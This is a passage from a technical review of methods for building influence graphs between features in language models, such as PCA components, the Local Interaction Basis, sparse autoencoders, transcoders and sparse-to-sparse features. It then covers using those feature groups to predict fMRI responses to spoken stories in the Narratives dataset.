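A component can affect another feature without affecting the output. For example, a layer 4 component may strongly change a layer 9 component that later layers do not use. The two would be linked in He and Toyoizumi's graph, but the layer 4 component could fail a test based on the output. Ahmad and colleagues also change all the weights from a node to the chosen targets at once, so they get one result per node and cannot tell how many sources each target has. A study of how features combine information needs to measure effects between features, but it can still use a significance test.

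In a matrix of 400 entries with no real influence, a significance threshold of 0.05 would produce about 20 false links. Bleher (2026), in *The Tangled Web They Weave*, uses a stricter test for effects between individual neurons. The test networks have seven or eight hidden neurons and sort points on a plane into four quadrants. For each pair of neurons, Bleher gradually changes the input until the first neuron is silent and records the change in the second. A pair counts as linked if the typical change over 128 inputs significantly exceeds 1% of the second neuron's usual standard deviation. Bleher also applies a Bonferroni correction, dividing the significance level of 0.01 by the number of pairs. Eight neurons form 56 ordered pairs, so a link needs a p-value below about 0.00018.

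The significance test needs a margin, though its size matters little. With 512 inputs, every margin from 0.1% to 20% of a standard deviation gave the same links in two hand-built networks. Without a margin, Bleher found more links and linked groups of neurons for every set of inputs, and for two sets the number was still growing between 256 and 512 inputs. The same would probably happen in a transformer, where almost every component has at least a tiny effect on every component above it. With a long enough text, a test without a margin could accept all 400 links, giving every component an in-degree of 20.

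Bleher's intervention is less suitable than the test because it changes the input, so two neurons that respond to the same property can change together even if neither affects the other. Some of the links even run from the second layer back to the first. The noise that He and Toyoizumi add directly to the lower layer avoids this problem, and it could be combined with Bleher's margin and correction for multiple tests.

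### Better measures and controls

**Scaling each target.** The right divisor for a column depends on the purpose. Dividing by the standard deviation of the component's response to noise gives every column the same noise floor. Dividing by the component's usual standard deviation during the story, as Bleher does for the margin, expresses each influence relative to the component's normal variation. Dividing by the column total gives the shares needed to calculate the effective number of sources.

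Some methods are unsuitable for measuring diversity even after scaling. Serrano and colleagues propose a disparity filter, which compares each share with what a random division of the node's total would produce. Under random division, each of a target's $k$ sources has a probability of $(1-p)^{k-1}$ of getting a share of at least $p$. With 20 sources and a threshold of 0.05, a source needs a share of more than 14.6% to keep its link, almost three times an equal share. A target could therefore have at most six links, and one that drew equally on all 20 sources would have none.

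The filter is good at finding unusually important connections, as intended. In the airport network, it kept 17% of the routes but 66% of the airports and 83% of the traffic. The software paper *backbone* (2022) gives a toy network in which the filter preserves the hubs and spokes, while a threshold at the mean weight performs poorly. But Lee, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Uncovering hidden dependency in weighted networks via information entropy*, point out that when all of a node's connections are equal, their own method keeps every one because all are equally important, while Serrano and colleagues' filter keeps none because none stands out.

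Lee and colleagues define a family of effective numbers that differ in how much weight they give to small shares. For component C in the example, counting the nonzero sources gives 2, a version based on Shannon entropy gives 1.51, and the formula with squared shares gives 1.32. The version with squared shares is a sensible choice for an influence matrix because many of the small entries may be noise.

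**Weighted degree.** Adding up a column's entries, instead of counting those above a threshold, gives its in-strength. *Traffic-driven model of the World Wide Web graph* describes strength as the natural generalisation of degree. Its advantage is that an entry just below the median counts almost as much as one just above it. *Revising clustering and small-worldness in brain networks* (2024) gives some evidence for using weights. In simulated networks with spurious connections, fully weighted measures of clustering recovered the true values better than measures that used only the presence or absence of links, even at the best possible threshold.

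In-strength doesn't measure diversity, though. In the example, B and C have almost the same in-strength (0.75 and 0.7), although B draws on three sources and C mostly on one. In-strength would be useful mainly as a control. He and Toyoizumi could form one pair of groups by effective number of sources and another by in-strength. If the groups based on in-strength matched the cortical hierarchy just as well, there would be little reason to explain the match by diversity.

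Before calculating shares, analysts need to subtract the noise floor, using a null matrix computed from unrelated random numbers. A floor of 0.5 would raise C's inputs to 1.1, 0.5 and 0.6, and its effective number of sources from 1.32 to 2.66.

An untrained network provides a different control. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found responses to social situations in a dead fish. It argues that researchers should compare their findings with results from the same network with random weights. In one demonstration, principal components from a language model with random weights correlated with the sentiment of film reviews at the 0.05 level, without correction for multiple tests. Bleher's experiments support using this control. In one of the two network designs, five of the twelve structures from untrained networks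 were larger than the corresponding structure from the trained network.

This comparison is especially useful for the influence matrix because the residual stream copies noise from layer 4 to layer 9 even in a version of OPT-125m with random weights. That version would show how unequal the in-degrees become through copying and PCA alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomising only some parts of a network, or rotating its activations at random. Randomising layers 5 to 9 would preserve what the model has learned up to layer 4 and remove the learned processing after it. Rotating the 20 components of layer 4 would test how far the groups depend on the particular axes PCA produces.

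He and Toyoizumi could also vary the threshold so that, for example, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% or 50% of the entries count as links, and report how many components change groups. In the example, a threshold of 0.15 gives in-degrees of 3, 3 and 1, so B ties for the highest, while a threshold at the median gives 3, 0 and 1, so B has the lowest.

Studies of real networks suggest that such changes can matter. *The thresholding problem and variability in the EEG graph network parameters* analysed electrical brain recordings and found that graph measures changed with the density of links, and that the choice of threshold could determine whether a difference between groups appeared. However, Yan, Jeub and colleagues (2018), in *Weight Thresholding on Complex Networks*, found that the division of real networks into densely connected groups survives even when most links are removed, while the behaviour of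 other properties depends on the network. This offers little reassurance here, because He and Toyoizumi group components by their number of links rather than by whether they connect mainly to each other.

A sweep reveals whether the groups depend on the threshold, but it doesn't separate strength from diversity. If $k_j(\theta)$ is the in-degree of component $j$ at threshold $\theta$, adding up the in-degrees over all possible thresholds gives

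$$\int_0^\infty k_j(\theta)\, d\theta = \sum_i C_{ij},$$

because an entry of 0.8 counts as a link at every threshold from 0 up to 0.8. The right-hand side is the in-strength, so a component can rank high throughout a sweep simply because all its inputs are strong.

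## Other features and other measures of influence

He and Toyoizumi's graph depends on their choice of 20 principal components to describe each layer. Different axes could give a higher-layer feature one source or twenty, even though the network's computation stayed the same. Several groups that study how networks work, without using brain data, have looked for features with fewer and more meaningful connections. They test a graph by removing edges or features and measuring how much the network's performance drops.

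### Axes that depend on the next layer

PCA's axes depend only on how activations vary within one layer. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, propose axes that also depend on how the next layer uses the activations. The idea builds on *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues, 2024), a theoretical paper about the many sets of weights that give a network the same behaviour. In an attention head, for example, two weight matrices affect the output only through their product, so the individual matrices contain arbitrary detail. The theory predicts that a description without such detail will be easier to interpret and have sparser interactions.

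Bushnaq and colleagues begin with PCA on each layer and discard only directions with practically no variance, while He and Toyoizumi discard 748 of 768. Bushnaq and colleagues then whiten the components, dividing each by its standard deviation so that all of them vary equally. After whitening, a derivative measures the effect of a typical change in a component. He and Toyoizumi's noise is equally large in every direction, so it isn't scaled to the typical change in each component.

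Next, Bushnaq and colleagues compute the Jacobian to the following layer for every input $x$ and combine the results in one matrix:

$$G_{ii'} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{x} \sum_{j} J_{ij}(x)\, J_{i'j}(x) .$$

$J_{ij}(x)$ is the rate at which feature $j$ of the next layer changes with whitened component $i$, and $n$ is the number of inputs. The new axes are the eigenvectors of $G$, which are also the singular vectors of all the Jacobians stacked together. Bushnaq and colleagues drop axes that have no effect on the next layer and scale the others by the strength of their effect. They start at the last layer, where they use ordinary principal components, and work backwards, because the best axes for one layer depend on the axes of the next layer.

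A small invented example shows what the rotation does. Suppose two whitened components, $x_1$ and $x_2$, determine two features of the next layer, $y_1 = 2(x_1 + x_2)$ and $y_2 = x_1 - x_2$. Both components affect both features, so the graph has four edges and each target has an in-degree of 2. The matrix is

$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 3 \\ 3 & 5 \end{pmatrix},$$

and its eigenvectors give the new axes $u_1 = (x_1 + x_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and $u_2 = (x_1 - x_2)/\sqrt{2}$. In these terms, $y_1 = 2\sqrt{2}\,u_1$ and $y_2 = \sqrt{2}\,u_2$. Only two edges remain and each target has an in-degree of 1, although the network computes exactly what it did before.

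In a real network, the Jacobian differs from input to input, but the same axes must be used for every input. Bushnaq and colleagues have not proved that their rotation always gives the sparsest possible graph in this case.

### Edges from integrated gradients

To measure the size of an edge, Bushnaq and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method for dividing a function's output among its inputs. They scale the lower layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, average the target's derivative along the way, and multiply this average by the source's activation:

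$$A_{ij}(x) = f_i(x) \int_0^1 \left. \frac{\partial F_j}{\partial z_i} \right|_{z = \alpha f(x)} d\alpha .$$

Here $f_i(x)$ is the activation of source $i$, and $F_j$ is the function that computes target $j$ from the lower layer. Bushnaq and colleagues rewrite their networks so that zero input gives zero output, which makes the attributions from all sources add up to the target's value.

The derivative that the noise method estimates measures how the target would respond to a small change in the source, while an attribution measures how much of the target's current value the source accounts for. If a source is inactive on an input, its attribution for that input is zero, no matter how sensitive the target is to the source.

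Positive and negative attributions would cancel in a simple average over the data, so Bushnaq and colleagues take the root mean square:

$$E_{ij} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n} \sum_x A_{ij}(x)^2} .$$

Integrating the gradient captures the multiplying feature $y = x_1 x_2$, which an averaged Jacobian misses. Each input gets an attribution of $x_1 x_2 / 2$. If the inputs are independent, with mean zero and variance 1, the root mean square of each attribution is 0.5, so the graph correctly shows two equal sources.

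Some effects still cancel in transformers because Bushnaq and colleagues add up a source feature's attributions from all earlier tokens before squaring. If a feature raises a target from one token and lowers it by the same amount from another, the edge reflects neither effect. The sum of absolute values over lags used by He and Toyoizumi prevents this cancellation, so combining the two approaches by squaring separately at each lag would be better than either alone.

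The calculation requires a lot of computation because a transformer has a derivative for every pair of tokens. Bushnaq and colleagues reduce it by multiplying the target tokens by random signs, adding them up and differentiating the sum. They found that one random draw per text was usually enough, and that computing time was better used on more text. The random signs don't alter the model's activations, unlike He and Toyoizumi's noise. Even with this method, computing the Jacobians for GPT-2 small, a model with 12 layers and 768 dimensions, took about 24 hours on a high-end graphics processor for 512,000 tokens.

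### How many edges a network needs

Bushnaq and colleagues then remove edges, starting with the smallest, to find the fewest edges that keep performance above a chosen level. To remove the edge from source $i$ to target $j$, they set source $i$ to zero only when computing target $j$. The number of remaining edges is therefore a result of the experiment, whereas He and Toyoizumi's median rule always gives 200.

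Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in the test. Setting features to zero may put the network in a state it never normally reaches, and the search works well only if an edge's size is a good guide to its importance.

The first test of the method used five transformers, trained from different random starting points to add two whole numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Each model had to reach 99.9% accuracy after edges were removed. Across the attention layer, all five models needed fewer edges with the new axes than with PCA, but across the MLP only three did. In one model, 133 edges across attention and 82 across the MLP were enough.

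The new axes included fewer irrelevant directions than the principal components did. Bushnaq and colleagues inspected the first 25 features between attention and the MLP in each model and found that 14 of the principal components, but only 3 of the new axes, had incoming edges and no outgoing ones. Such components matter for He and Toyoizumi's method because a component can have a high in-degree even if no later layer uses it.

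The second test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The networks had two hidden layers of 60 neurons and classified 46.6% to 48.4% of the images correctly, slightly better than the 41% that a simple regression on the pixels achieves. In all five networks, the new axes needed fewer edges than PCA between every pair of layers. In one network, keeping just 25 edges between each pair of layers changed accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. Two layers of 60 features have 3,600 possible edges, so fewer than 1% were necessary.

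In the same networks, the method found a single direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles, while PCA spread this distinction over several components. To check the interpretation, Bushnaq and colleagues set the value along this direction to the average for each image's correct category, which raised accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%.

The results on language models were much weaker. In GPT-2 small, Bushnaq and colleagues could remove 80% to 95% of the edges with either set of axes before the model's prediction loss rose by 0.1, which they call a relatively large increase. The new axes usually allowed slightly more removals, but the difference was noisy. In TinyStories-1M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, the new axes needed fewer edges than PCA in every attention and MLP layer. Bushnaq and colleagues wanted to divide the model into parts that a person could understand,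 and even an improvement from 80% to 90% removable edges would not be enough for that.

A graph that keeps 5% to 20% of its edges is still dense. Between two layers of 768 features, an average target would have roughly 40 to 150 sources. The features were also no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for groups of features that connect mainly to each other, an alternative to grouping by in-degree. They found such groups in some of the addition models, where the groups matched parts of the calculation, but found no evidence of them in the language models.

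Their results suggest two problems for He and Toyoizumi's graphs. A token's position in the text accounted for about 97% of the variance along the first four of the new axes in GPT-2 small, and PCA gave very similar results. Position features also had strong edges to most features across attention. He and Toyoizumi used GPT-2 to check their main analysis, and some of its 20 components probably encode position. Links from these components would provide little evidence about how the model combines meanings.

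The other problem is layer normalisation, the rescaling step that the formula for the residual stream leaves out. It divides every feature by a quantity that depends on all of them, so every source affects every target at least slightly. Bushnaq and colleagues give this quantity its own node to keep the graph readable. The noise in He and Toyoizumi's method passes through the same step, and their matrix doesn't separate the effect of normalisation from other influences.

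### Graphs of sparse autoencoder units

Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that their method failed on language models because it allows at most one feature per dimension. A model may represent more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and letting the directions overlap. This is called superposition, and it can work if only a few concepts are active at a time. If a model does this, no rotation of 768 axes could separate several thousand concepts.

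Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for these overlapping directions. An SAE rewrites an activation vector $x$ as

$$x = \sum_i f_i(x)\, v_i + b + \varepsilon(x) ,$$

where the $v_i$ are fixed directions, the $f_i(x)$ are activations that are mostly zero, $b$ is a constant and $\varepsilon(x)$ is whatever the SAE fails to reproduce. Its training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the total activation, which keeps the number of active units small.

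In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) build graphs from such units in Pythia-70M, a small public language model. They train SAEs on the output of each attention layer, the output of each MLP and the residual stream. Each SAE has 64 times as many units as its input has dimensions. A node is one SAE unit at one token position, or the reconstruction error at that position. Because the errors are nodes, the graph accounts for the whole model, including the 1% to 15% of the variance that the SAEs miss.

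The graph explains one behaviour at a time, such as choosing between "is" and "are". For a pair of inputs like "The teacher" and "The teachers", Marks and colleagues measure how strongly the model prefers one verb form, using a score $m$. The importance of a node $a$ is its indirect effect,

$$\text{IE} = m\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid a = a_{\text{patch}}\right) - m\left(x_{\text{clean}}\right) .$$

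They run the model on the first input, but with the node set to its value on the second input, and measure the change in the score. Doing this for every unit would take too long, so they approximate the effect with derivatives averaged over ten steps between the two values. They approximate the effect of each edge in a similar way. They keep nodes and edges whose average effects exceed chosen thresholds.

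Averaging over input pairs is unlikely to cause cancellation here, because every pair switches the subject between singular and plural, and the score always compares the verb form correct for one input with the form correct for the other. A unit that promotes agreement should therefore have an effect with the same sign in most pairs. A story has no such score, so He and Toyoizumi could not apply this method directly to their transcript.

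Marks and colleagues test a graph by setting each node outside it to that node's average value. They define faithfulness as the share of the model's performance that remains. It is 1 if the graph does as well as the full model and 0 if it does no better than a model with every node set to its average. Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance, while about 1,500 neurons (here, any raw dimensions of the activations) were needed to explain half.

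This comparison favours SAEs somewhat, because an error node counts as one node but contains a whole vector of activations. When Marks and colleagues removed the error nodes of the residual stream, performance dropped severely, so these errors contain information that the model needs. Removing the errors of the attention and MLP outputs reduced performance less.

Graphs small enough to read also leave out a lot. For sentences like "The athlete that the managers like", Marks and colleagues used a high threshold and got a graph with 86 nodes. It includes units that detect whether the subject is singular or plural, detect the start of the relative clause, or promote the matching verb. Its faithfulness is 0.21, so about four-fifths of the model's performance depends on parts outside the graph.

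A practical experiment by Marks and colleagues provides better evidence that the SAE units are useful. They trained a classifier to distinguish professors from nurses using only biographies of male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. They found 67 SAE units in the graph for this task, judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession and switched those 55 off. On data balanced for gender, the accuracy for profession rose from 61.9% to 88.5%. The classifier's answers matched the person's gender 87.4% of the time before the change and 54.0% afterwards, close to chance. The researchers could not do the same with neurons, because almost none had a meaning they could recognise.

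### Attribution graphs from transcoders

An SAE describes activations but leaves the MLP between them as a complicated nonlinear function. A transcoder replaces the MLP with a layer of sparse units that predicts the MLP's output from its input. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a unit takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They trained transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

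They draw a separate attribution graph for each prompt. Its nodes are the active transcoder units at each token, the input tokens, the errors of the transcoder, and the likely next tokens. To make the influence between units linear, Ameisen and colleagues fix two things at the values they have on that prompt: the attention patterns, which determine how much information moves between tokens, and the divisors in layer normalisation. The edge from a source unit $s$ to a target unit $t$ is then

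$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t} ,$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s \to t}$ is the combined weight of all direct paths between the two. The edges entering a unit add up to its input, before a threshold sets small values to zero. For example, a source with an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1 to the target's input.

An edge in an attribution graph shows only direct influence. If one unit affects another through a third, the graph shows a path with two edges. Each entry in He and Toyoizumi's matrix instead combines every route from layer 4 to layer 9. A layer 9 component with 12 links might therefore receive information from 12 sources directly, or from one intermediate feature that has already combined them. The matrix can't distinguish these cases, although they are very different ways of integrating information.

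Because the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph also shows what information moves from one token to another but not why the model moved it. For example, Ameisen and colleagues give the 18-layer model the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which it continues with "DAG". The graph shows separate paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the letters they contribute. The word "National" has almost no influence in the graph, and the researchers suspect that it mainly affects where the model attends. The matrix of He and Toyoizumi includes this influence because they let attention respond to their noise.

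### Pruning and checking an attribution graph

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To find the important ones, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the total entering its target. These are the same shares that determine the effective number of sources, so an analyst could calculate that number from an attribution graph without choosing a threshold. If $P$ is the matrix of shares, the total influence along paths of every length is

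$$B = P + P^2 + P^3 + \dots = (I - P)^{-1} - I .$$

Suppose unit A supplies 40% of unit B's input, and B supplies half of the output's input. The path through B contributes 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 to A's influence on the output. If A also supplies 10% of the output's input directly, its total influence is 0.3. Ameisen and colleagues keep the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This pruning typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

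How much to prune a graph is partly subjective. A graph's completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from units and tokens rather than errors. For another acronym, light pruning left 236 nodes and a completeness score of 0.87, the default setting left 55 nodes and a score of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes and a score of 0.58.

Errors are a larger problem in these models than in small ones. The reconstruction error was about 11.5% for the 18-layer model's biggest transcoder, which had 10 million units, and 21.7% for Haiku's biggest, which had 30 million. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced all the MLPs of the 18-layer model with the transcoder, the modified model predicted the same next token as the original in half of the test cases. These excluded easy cases, in which the original gave its prediction a probability above 80%. For the graph of a single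 prompt, they add the errors back in so that the output matches exactly, but error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph doesn't show where the errors come from.

A matching output doesn't guarantee that the graph describes the model's real mechanism, so Ameisen and colleagues also intervened on the original model. When they switched off one unit, the changes in other units had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence that the graph predicted. They also compared the effects of disturbances in the original model and in the replacement used for the graph. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences became much larger over further layers. An attribution graph would therefore be less reliable between layers 4 and 9 than between neighbouring layers.

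One example is the sum 36 + 59 in Haiku. The graph shows one path for the last digits and others for the approximate size of the answer. When the researchers suppressed the units for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the same tens digit. Suppressing the units for a number ending in 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92. The interventions support the separation into paths but not a complete account of the calculation.

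Cross-layer transcoders also simplify how the graph shows copying. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a chain of seven units that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer version reduced the chain to units in the first layer. This makes the graph easier to read and would stop repeated copies from looking like separate sources. But the original model may strengthen the concept step by step, in which case the shorter graph misrepresents how the model works.

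He and Toyoizumi need a graph that applies to a whole text, which is also difficult to get from transcoders. The fixed weights between units don't depend on the prompt, but Ameisen and colleagues found that many of the largest ones connect units that are never active together, and so never affect the model's behaviour. They call this interference. Multiplying the weights by a measure of how often two units are active together gave more interpretable connections, although this measure sometimes influenced the result more than the weight itself. The noise method has a similar weakness, because it disturbs directions whether or not the current text uses them.

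### The methods in 2026

*Circuit-Tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source library for building attribution graphs, which previously required a laboratory's private tools. Anthropic released the library, and people can also use it through the website Neuronpedia. It works with any model for which someone has trained transcoders, and it lets users set a unit to a chosen value and observe the output. He and Toyoizumi's main model, OPT-125m, would first need its own transcoders.

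Researchers still disagree about which features to use. The title of *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) contradicts the common view that neurons give large, unreadable graphs. The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because the number of neurons in a graph depends on which dimensions count as neurons and how an analyst selects them. Marks and colleagues included the dimensions of the residual stream among the neurons. These dimensions have no nonlinearity of their own, so they are less likely to match single concepts than an MLP's hidden neurons are. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) concerns a different solution, in which the model has few nonzero weights and so fewer connections to explain. This can't help with an existing model such as OPT-125m.

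### Training features to match across layers

SAEs for different layers learn their units separately, so a unit in one layer may have no clear counterpart in the next. Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026), in *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, train the units of each layer to predict those of the next. At layer $t$, an encoder turns the activations into sparse units and keeps the 32 with the highest values. A decoder uses them to predict the activations of layer $t+1$, and the encoder of that layer turns the prediction into sparse units again. The training reduces the difference between these predicted units and the ones that the real activations produce:

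$$L^{(t)} = \left\lVert \hat{z}^{(t+1)} - z^{(t+1)} \right\rVert^2 .$$

The last layer has no next layer to predict, so its units learn to reproduce the model's output probabilities. Training then moves backwards through the model one layer at a time, in the same order as the Local Interaction Basis. A preliminary phase trains every layer to predict the next layer's ordinary activations with 64 active units.

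Kaneko and colleagues measure the linear coupling between each pair of units by multiplying the decoder weights of one layer by the encoder weights of the next. For each source, they then calculate the share of its total coupling that goes to its five strongest targets. In GPT-2 small, this share was 0.495 for sparse-to-sparse features, 0.315 for cross-layer transcoders and 0.206 for ordinary SAEs. The effective number of targets, based on entropy, was 16 for sparse-to-sparse features and 51 for SAEs. Sparse-to-sparse features had the most concentrated connections in all eight models tested.

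The training aims for concentrated connections, so this result is weak evidence about the models, as Kaneko and colleagues recognise. They treat ablation as a more independent test, switching off the 1, 2, 4 or 8 most active units in a layer and measuring how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. Averaged over the eight models, the increase was 0.216 for sparse-to-sparse features and 0.185 for the closest competitor, a type of SAE trained on the model's output. The competitor did better in the smallest Pythia model tested, with 0.179 against 0.168.

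Active units might matter only because removing them changes the activations a lot. To control for this, Kaneko and colleagues compared the most active units in GPT-2 Large with other active units whose removal disturbed the activations to a similar extent. Removing the most active units had 1.52 times the effect of removing the others, and the ratio for the competitor was 1.37. This supports the claim that the training concentrates important information in the most active units, but it doesn't test any particular connection, because the researchers removed units rather than edges.

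Their control experiments are more informative about graphs. One control continued the preliminary training for just as long, still predicting ordinary activations. In GPT-2 Large, the share for the five strongest targets was 0.314, compared with 0.545 for sparse-to-sparse features, so the gain comes from the sparse target, not from extra training. Another control skipped the prediction and used each layer's activations unchanged as the guess for the next layer. A linear fit still explained 32% of the variation in the next layer's unit scores, compared with 59% for the trained features. Much of the apparent correspondence between layers therefore comes from copying through the residual stream.

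In a third control, Kaneko and colleagues learned a direct map from one layer's units to the next layer's units, without passing through the model's activations. This map had the most concentrated connections of all, with a share of 0.766, but explained only 31% of the variation in the unit scores, slightly less than plain copying. A very sparse graph can therefore be a poor description of the relation between layers.

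Following the strongest connection from layer to layer shows what some of the features do. A unit for positive evaluations, which responds to phrases like "highly recommended", kept a clear successor from layer 14 to layer 17 of GPT-2 Large. Another unit, for speech, split into one for the content and one for the speaker. Kaneko and colleagues also used two language models to describe 50 pairs of connected units and judge whether both units in a pair expressed the same concept. The models judged that the units shared a concept in 72% of the sparse-to-sparse pairs, 48% of the competitor's pairs and 2% of random pairs.

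This preference for clear successors makes the method a doubtful choice for testing He and Toyoizumi's hypothesis. They are looking for features that combine information from many sources, and a training method that rewards predictable units may avoid such features or split them into simpler ones. In-degrees would then partly reflect the training objective. SAE units trained without regard to the next layer don't have this bias, and edges based on the root mean square would capture influences that change sign depending on context.

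| Method | Feature | Edge | Threshold | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and Toyoizumi | 20 principal components per layer | Average product of noise and response, summed over lags | Median of the matrix | Other layers and models; comparison with fMRI |
| Ahmad and colleagues | Nodes of an image classifier | Change in a class score after weakening a node's weights | Significance test at 0.05 | Repeated runs; masking critical nodes |
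| Bushnaq and colleagues | Whitened principal components, rotated by the Jacobian | Root mean square of integrated gradients | Fewest edges that preserve performance | Removing edges; comparison with PCA |
| Marks and colleagues | SAE units and errors at each token | Approximate effect on a task score | Chosen cutoffs for nodes and edges | Setting other nodes to their average; editing a classifier |
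| Ameisen and colleagues | Active transcoder units, tokens, errors and outputs | Activation times weight, with attention fixed | Influence on the output | Changing units in the original model |
| Kaneko and colleagues | Sparse units trained to predict the next layer's | Decoder weights times encoder weights | None; share of the five strongest targets | Removing active units; steering the output |

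## Predicting brain activity from each feature group

He and Toyoizumi use the two halves of layer 9, with 10 principal components each, to predict brain activity recorded while people listened to stories. If their hypothesis is right, the half with many incoming links should have its largest advantage in higher cortical areas.

### The Narratives recordings

The brain data come from Narratives, a public collection of fMRI scans. *The "Narratives" fMRI dataset for evaluating models of naturalistic language comprehension* (Nastase, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes recordings from 345 people who listened to 27 stories at Princeton between 2011 and 2018. The stories last 3 to 56 minutes each and total 4.6 hours and about 43,000 words. All the scans have a repetition time (TR) of 1.5 seconds.

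Each participant heard only some of the stories. For example, 82 people heard the seven-minute "Pie Man", and 25 heard the 56-minute "The 21st Year". Together, the participants provide 369,496 images, but these cover only 11,149 different stretches of speech because many people heard the same story.

The collection includes transcripts with the start and end time of each word, so researchers can assign a language model's tokens to images. An image covers about four words on average. The alignment software failed to locate 1.8% of the words.

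A transcript doesn't fully determine how people understand a story. Before hearing "Pretty Mouth and Green My Eyes", half of the 40 listeners read a passage implying that the main character was having an affair, and the other half read that his friend was unjustly paranoid. A language model that reads only the story produces the same activations for both groups, so it can't predict any difference in brain activity between them.

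He and Toyoizumi used a version of the recordings that Nastase and colleagues had already cleaned and smoothed. Cleaning removes signals related to head motion, gradual trends, and fluctuations that take longer than 128 seconds per cycle. Smoothing blurs each image to a common level of about 6 millimetres. The blurring makes it easier to compare people whose brain areas lie in slightly different places, but it loses fine detail and makes neighbouring points more similar.

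### The regression

After averaging the components within each TR, He and Toyoizumi allow for the slow blood response with delayed copies of the features, so that the regression predicts each image from the words a few images earlier:

$$\hat{y}_{v,t} = \sum_{d} \sum_{j} w_{v,d,j}\; z_{j,\,t-d} .$$

Here $z_{j,t}$ is the average of component $j$ during image $t$, $d$ is a delay measured in images, and $w_{v,d,j}$ is the weight of that component at that delay for voxel $v$. Because each delay has its own weight, the regression can fit a faster response in one voxel than in another.

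The preprint's description of the delays is ambiguous. In his open review, Samuel Nastase asks whether there are five, from 2 to 6 TRs, which would cover 3 to 9 seconds after a word. If so, 20 components give 100 weights per voxel, and each group of 10 gives 50. A participant who heard only "Pie Man" has 282 brain images from the story, so an unrestricted regression could easily fit noise.

Ridge regression limits this by penalising large weights. If $Z$ contains all the delayed features and $y_v$ is the voxel's signal, the weights are

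$$\hat{w}_v = \arg\min_w \; \lVert y_v - Zw \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2 = (Z^\top Z + \lambda I)^{-1} Z^\top y_v .$$

The first term measures the prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary regression, while a very large $\lambda$ pushes all the weights towards zero.

The penalty shrinks the weights of low-variance features most. For a single feature with variance $s^2$ and $n$ images, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary weight by $ns^2/(ns^2 + \lambda)$. With 300 images and $\lambda = 300$, a feature with variance 4 keeps 80% of its weight, and one with variance 0.25 keeps 20%. Principal components have very unequal variances, so if the high in-degree group contains most of the leading components, the penalty will give that group an advantage. Scaling every component to the same variance before the regression avoids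 this.

Choosing the $\lambda$ that works best on the test data would inflate the accuracy, so He and Toyoizumi use nested cross-validation. The analyst sets aside part of the recording for testing, divides the rest again to compare values of $\lambda$, refits the model with the best value, and predicts the part set aside. The analyst then repeats the procedure with a different part as the test data. Each part should be a continuous stretch of the recording, because neighbouring images are so similar that a test image surrounded by training images is easy to predict.

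### Accuracy at different layers

Before comparing the groups, He and Toyoizumi checked how well whole layers of OPT-125m predict the recordings. The average correlation across all voxels was 0.0268 for layer 1, 0.0352 for layer 5, 0.0429 for layer 9 and 0.0403 for layer 12.

These values are small partly because they are averaged over the entire cortex. Nastase objects that many of the voxels play no role in language, so high accuracy wouldn't be expected there. He suggests averaging over known language areas or over voxels that respond similarly in different listeners. But random variation doesn't explain the average of 0.0429. When He and Toyoizumi shuffled the language features and repeated the fit, the accuracies centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.003, although Nastase warns that such shuffling may make the test too lenient.

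Other models give averages of a similar size. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) examines mBERT, a multilingual model with 12 layers, and averages its scores within large brain networks. The highest score was 0.038 in the default mode network and 0.016 in the dorsal attention network. The networks ranked in almost the same order at every layer and in three languages. This supports He and Toyoizumi's decision to look for a hierarchy within a layer.

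Part of the brain signal also can't be predicted from the story. Nastase and colleagues estimated how much by correlating each listener's activity with the average of the other listeners, as Lerner and colleagues did. In early auditory cortex, this correlation averaged 0.55 on the left and 0.49 on the right. A model that makes the same prediction for every listener can hardly do better than the average of many other listeners, so the correlation gives a rough upper limit on the model's performance, called a noise ceiling. The limit is lower in areas where responses are weaker or differ more between listeners.

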